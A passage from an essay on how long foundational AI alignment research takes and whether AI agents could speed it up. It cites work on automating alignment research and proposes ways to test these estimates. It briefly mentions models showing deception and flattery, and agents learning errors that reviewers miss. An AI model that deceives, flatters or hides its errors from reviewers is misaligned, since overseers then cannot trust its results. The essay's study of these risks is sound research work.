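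These two cases fit the historical range of one to six years for a framework whose ingredients already exist. We can infer very little from them about *C* for alignment as a whole, because nobody knows how many such results the chain contains. A 25-year chain would have room for about nine results that took as long as logical induction, or six that took as long as the first version of infra-Bayesianism. If Demski and Garrabrant's four subproblems each need one result of this size, solving all four would take 11 to 16 years in sequence or three to four in parallel. Connecting the results to each other and to real AI systems would take more time. Both cases are also successes, at least as mathematics, and research programmes that fail seldom leave a record with dates.

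### What people with different estimates would do now

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares expects at most a handful of years between an early form of human-level AI and the deadline. Five years would be far too short for people to complete a 25-year chain, but machines that thought five times as fast, the bottom of the estimated range for *s*, could do it if no step involved waiting. So the argument from serial time no longer establishes his conclusion by itself. For the conclusion to hold, there must be substantial waits, a longer chain (he does think 25 years is fast), or machines that can't do this kind of work or that nobody can trust with it.

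His inputs favour gaining calendar time and starting the longest chains early. He wanted many more people in agent foundations, but was too pessimistic about the field to want everyone there. MIRI has since focused almost entirely on gaining calendar time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo (2024) called it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and made policy and communications the institute's main work. Later that year, MIRI (2024) parted ways with its agent foundations team. One reader was surprised, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time. The formula supports this point, because a pause brings a theory closer only if somebody works on the chain during it, though it needn't be MIRI.

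Christiano's earlier view, that safety work isn't especially hard to divide, implies that *C* is small and that much of the work can be done in parallel. On that view, it makes sense to hire widely now and to expect large numbers of AI copies to help later, even if each copy thinks no faster than a person.

Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, shares Soares's fear that the existing teams may not have enough serial time, and concludes that the field needs more teams, working on programmes that would fail for different reasons. He thinks the field is short of research leads, who can take responsibility for a whole approach, and that good mentoring is the best way to get more of them. Soares also thinks leaders pursue their own approaches, but he sees this as a reason why adding them saves so little time.

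Much of this disagreement is about how much the time required varies between approaches. Suppose again that an approach takes ten years plus a random time averaging 20. One attempt then takes 30 years of thought on average, and the fastest of twenty takes 11. With machines arriving in year 3 and a deadline in year 5, trying one approach requires *s* = 13.5, while trying twenty in parallel requires about 4. If every approach took exactly 30 years, trying twenty would still require *s* = 13.5.

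People who expect AI to do the research have good results to cite. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. The team thinks a shortage of researchers holds alignment back, since there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. In Anthropic's later experiments on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. In both projects the agents had a score to improve. The results therefore support waiting for automated researchers on problems with a score, but are much weaker evidence for waiting on problems where nobody has one.

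Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment work because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging, and less optimistic about other kinds. His *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the aim as a race between two feedback loops, in which safety progress has to outpace capabilities progress or hold it back at every stage. One of Soares's readers had a hopeful version, in which rough alignment methods only have to be good enough for the next generation of AI, which then helps improve them for the generation after. The relevant *C* would then be the length of the next step, which might be months, so a 25-year chain wouldn't have to fit before any single deadline.

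Bowkis and colleagues doubt this plan even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how far a test result applies to a more powerful model. Agents trained on those judgements will learn to make errors that reviewers don't notice. Copies of one system also tend to make the same errors, so a lot of evidence from them may be worth little more than a small amount. In most sciences later results expose such errors, but in alignment they could go unnoticed until they cause a catastrophe.

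The formula estimates when the machines will finish a result, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that the result might be wrong. If a theory has ten steps and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing an error that nobody catches, the chance that at least one step is wrong is about 40 per cent. Working faster doesn't reduce this risk unless some of the time saved goes into checking. They propose research on better ways to supervise hard judgements, and on predicting when agents that do well on easier tasks will also make these judgements well.

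It is also uncertain whether current models can do the thinking. In a 2026 thread, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist whose colleague tries to hand work to language models about once a day reports that they are good at finding known facts and sometimes combine a few of them into a proof. They were "almost always useless" for anything new. When asked about more recent models, the colleague said they were better at what earlier ones could already do, and was still testing the rest. By October, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a study of how people can fail to cooperate with their own future selves, credited AI with substantial help in developing its mathematics, though a person had chosen the subject.

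### Signs that an estimate is wrong

Researchers could test several of these inputs within months. To measure *s*, they could give people and agents the same unsolved theoretical problem, about as large as the step from Garrabrant's test to logical induction. They couldn't use that step because the models have read the paper. At 33 times human speed, agents should need about two and a half weeks for what took him 18 months. If they succeed in an afternoon, the estimate of *s* is too low or people's chains contain many steps that a machine can skip. If they have no result after six months, more speed probably won't help, and the money for faster copies is better spent on people or different models.

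Companies could also log how long their agents wait for experiments, training runs and approval. If the agents spend more time waiting than thinking, the company should focus on shortening the waits.

The best evidence about the length of the chain would be separate groups arriving at the same concept, as Church and Turing did with computability. That would suggest that the ingredients are ready and only a few years of the chain remain. If differently trained models each produce their own framework and none can use another's results, they resemble Soares's research leaders, and the field may have several rounds left. A framework that its own users replace every few years would also suggest that several rounds remain, although new notation alone wouldn't.

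Giving identical teams of AI agents to specialists and to able newcomers could settle much of the argument between the additive and multiplicative models. If the specialists' teams get much further, human study now is worth more than the additive model allows. Researchers could test Nesov's claim by giving half the teams an unfinished programme such as Kosoy's and the other half only the problem. They could find out how many wrong steps reviewers miss by hiding a few bad definitions in otherwise sound theories and counting how many the reviewers catch.
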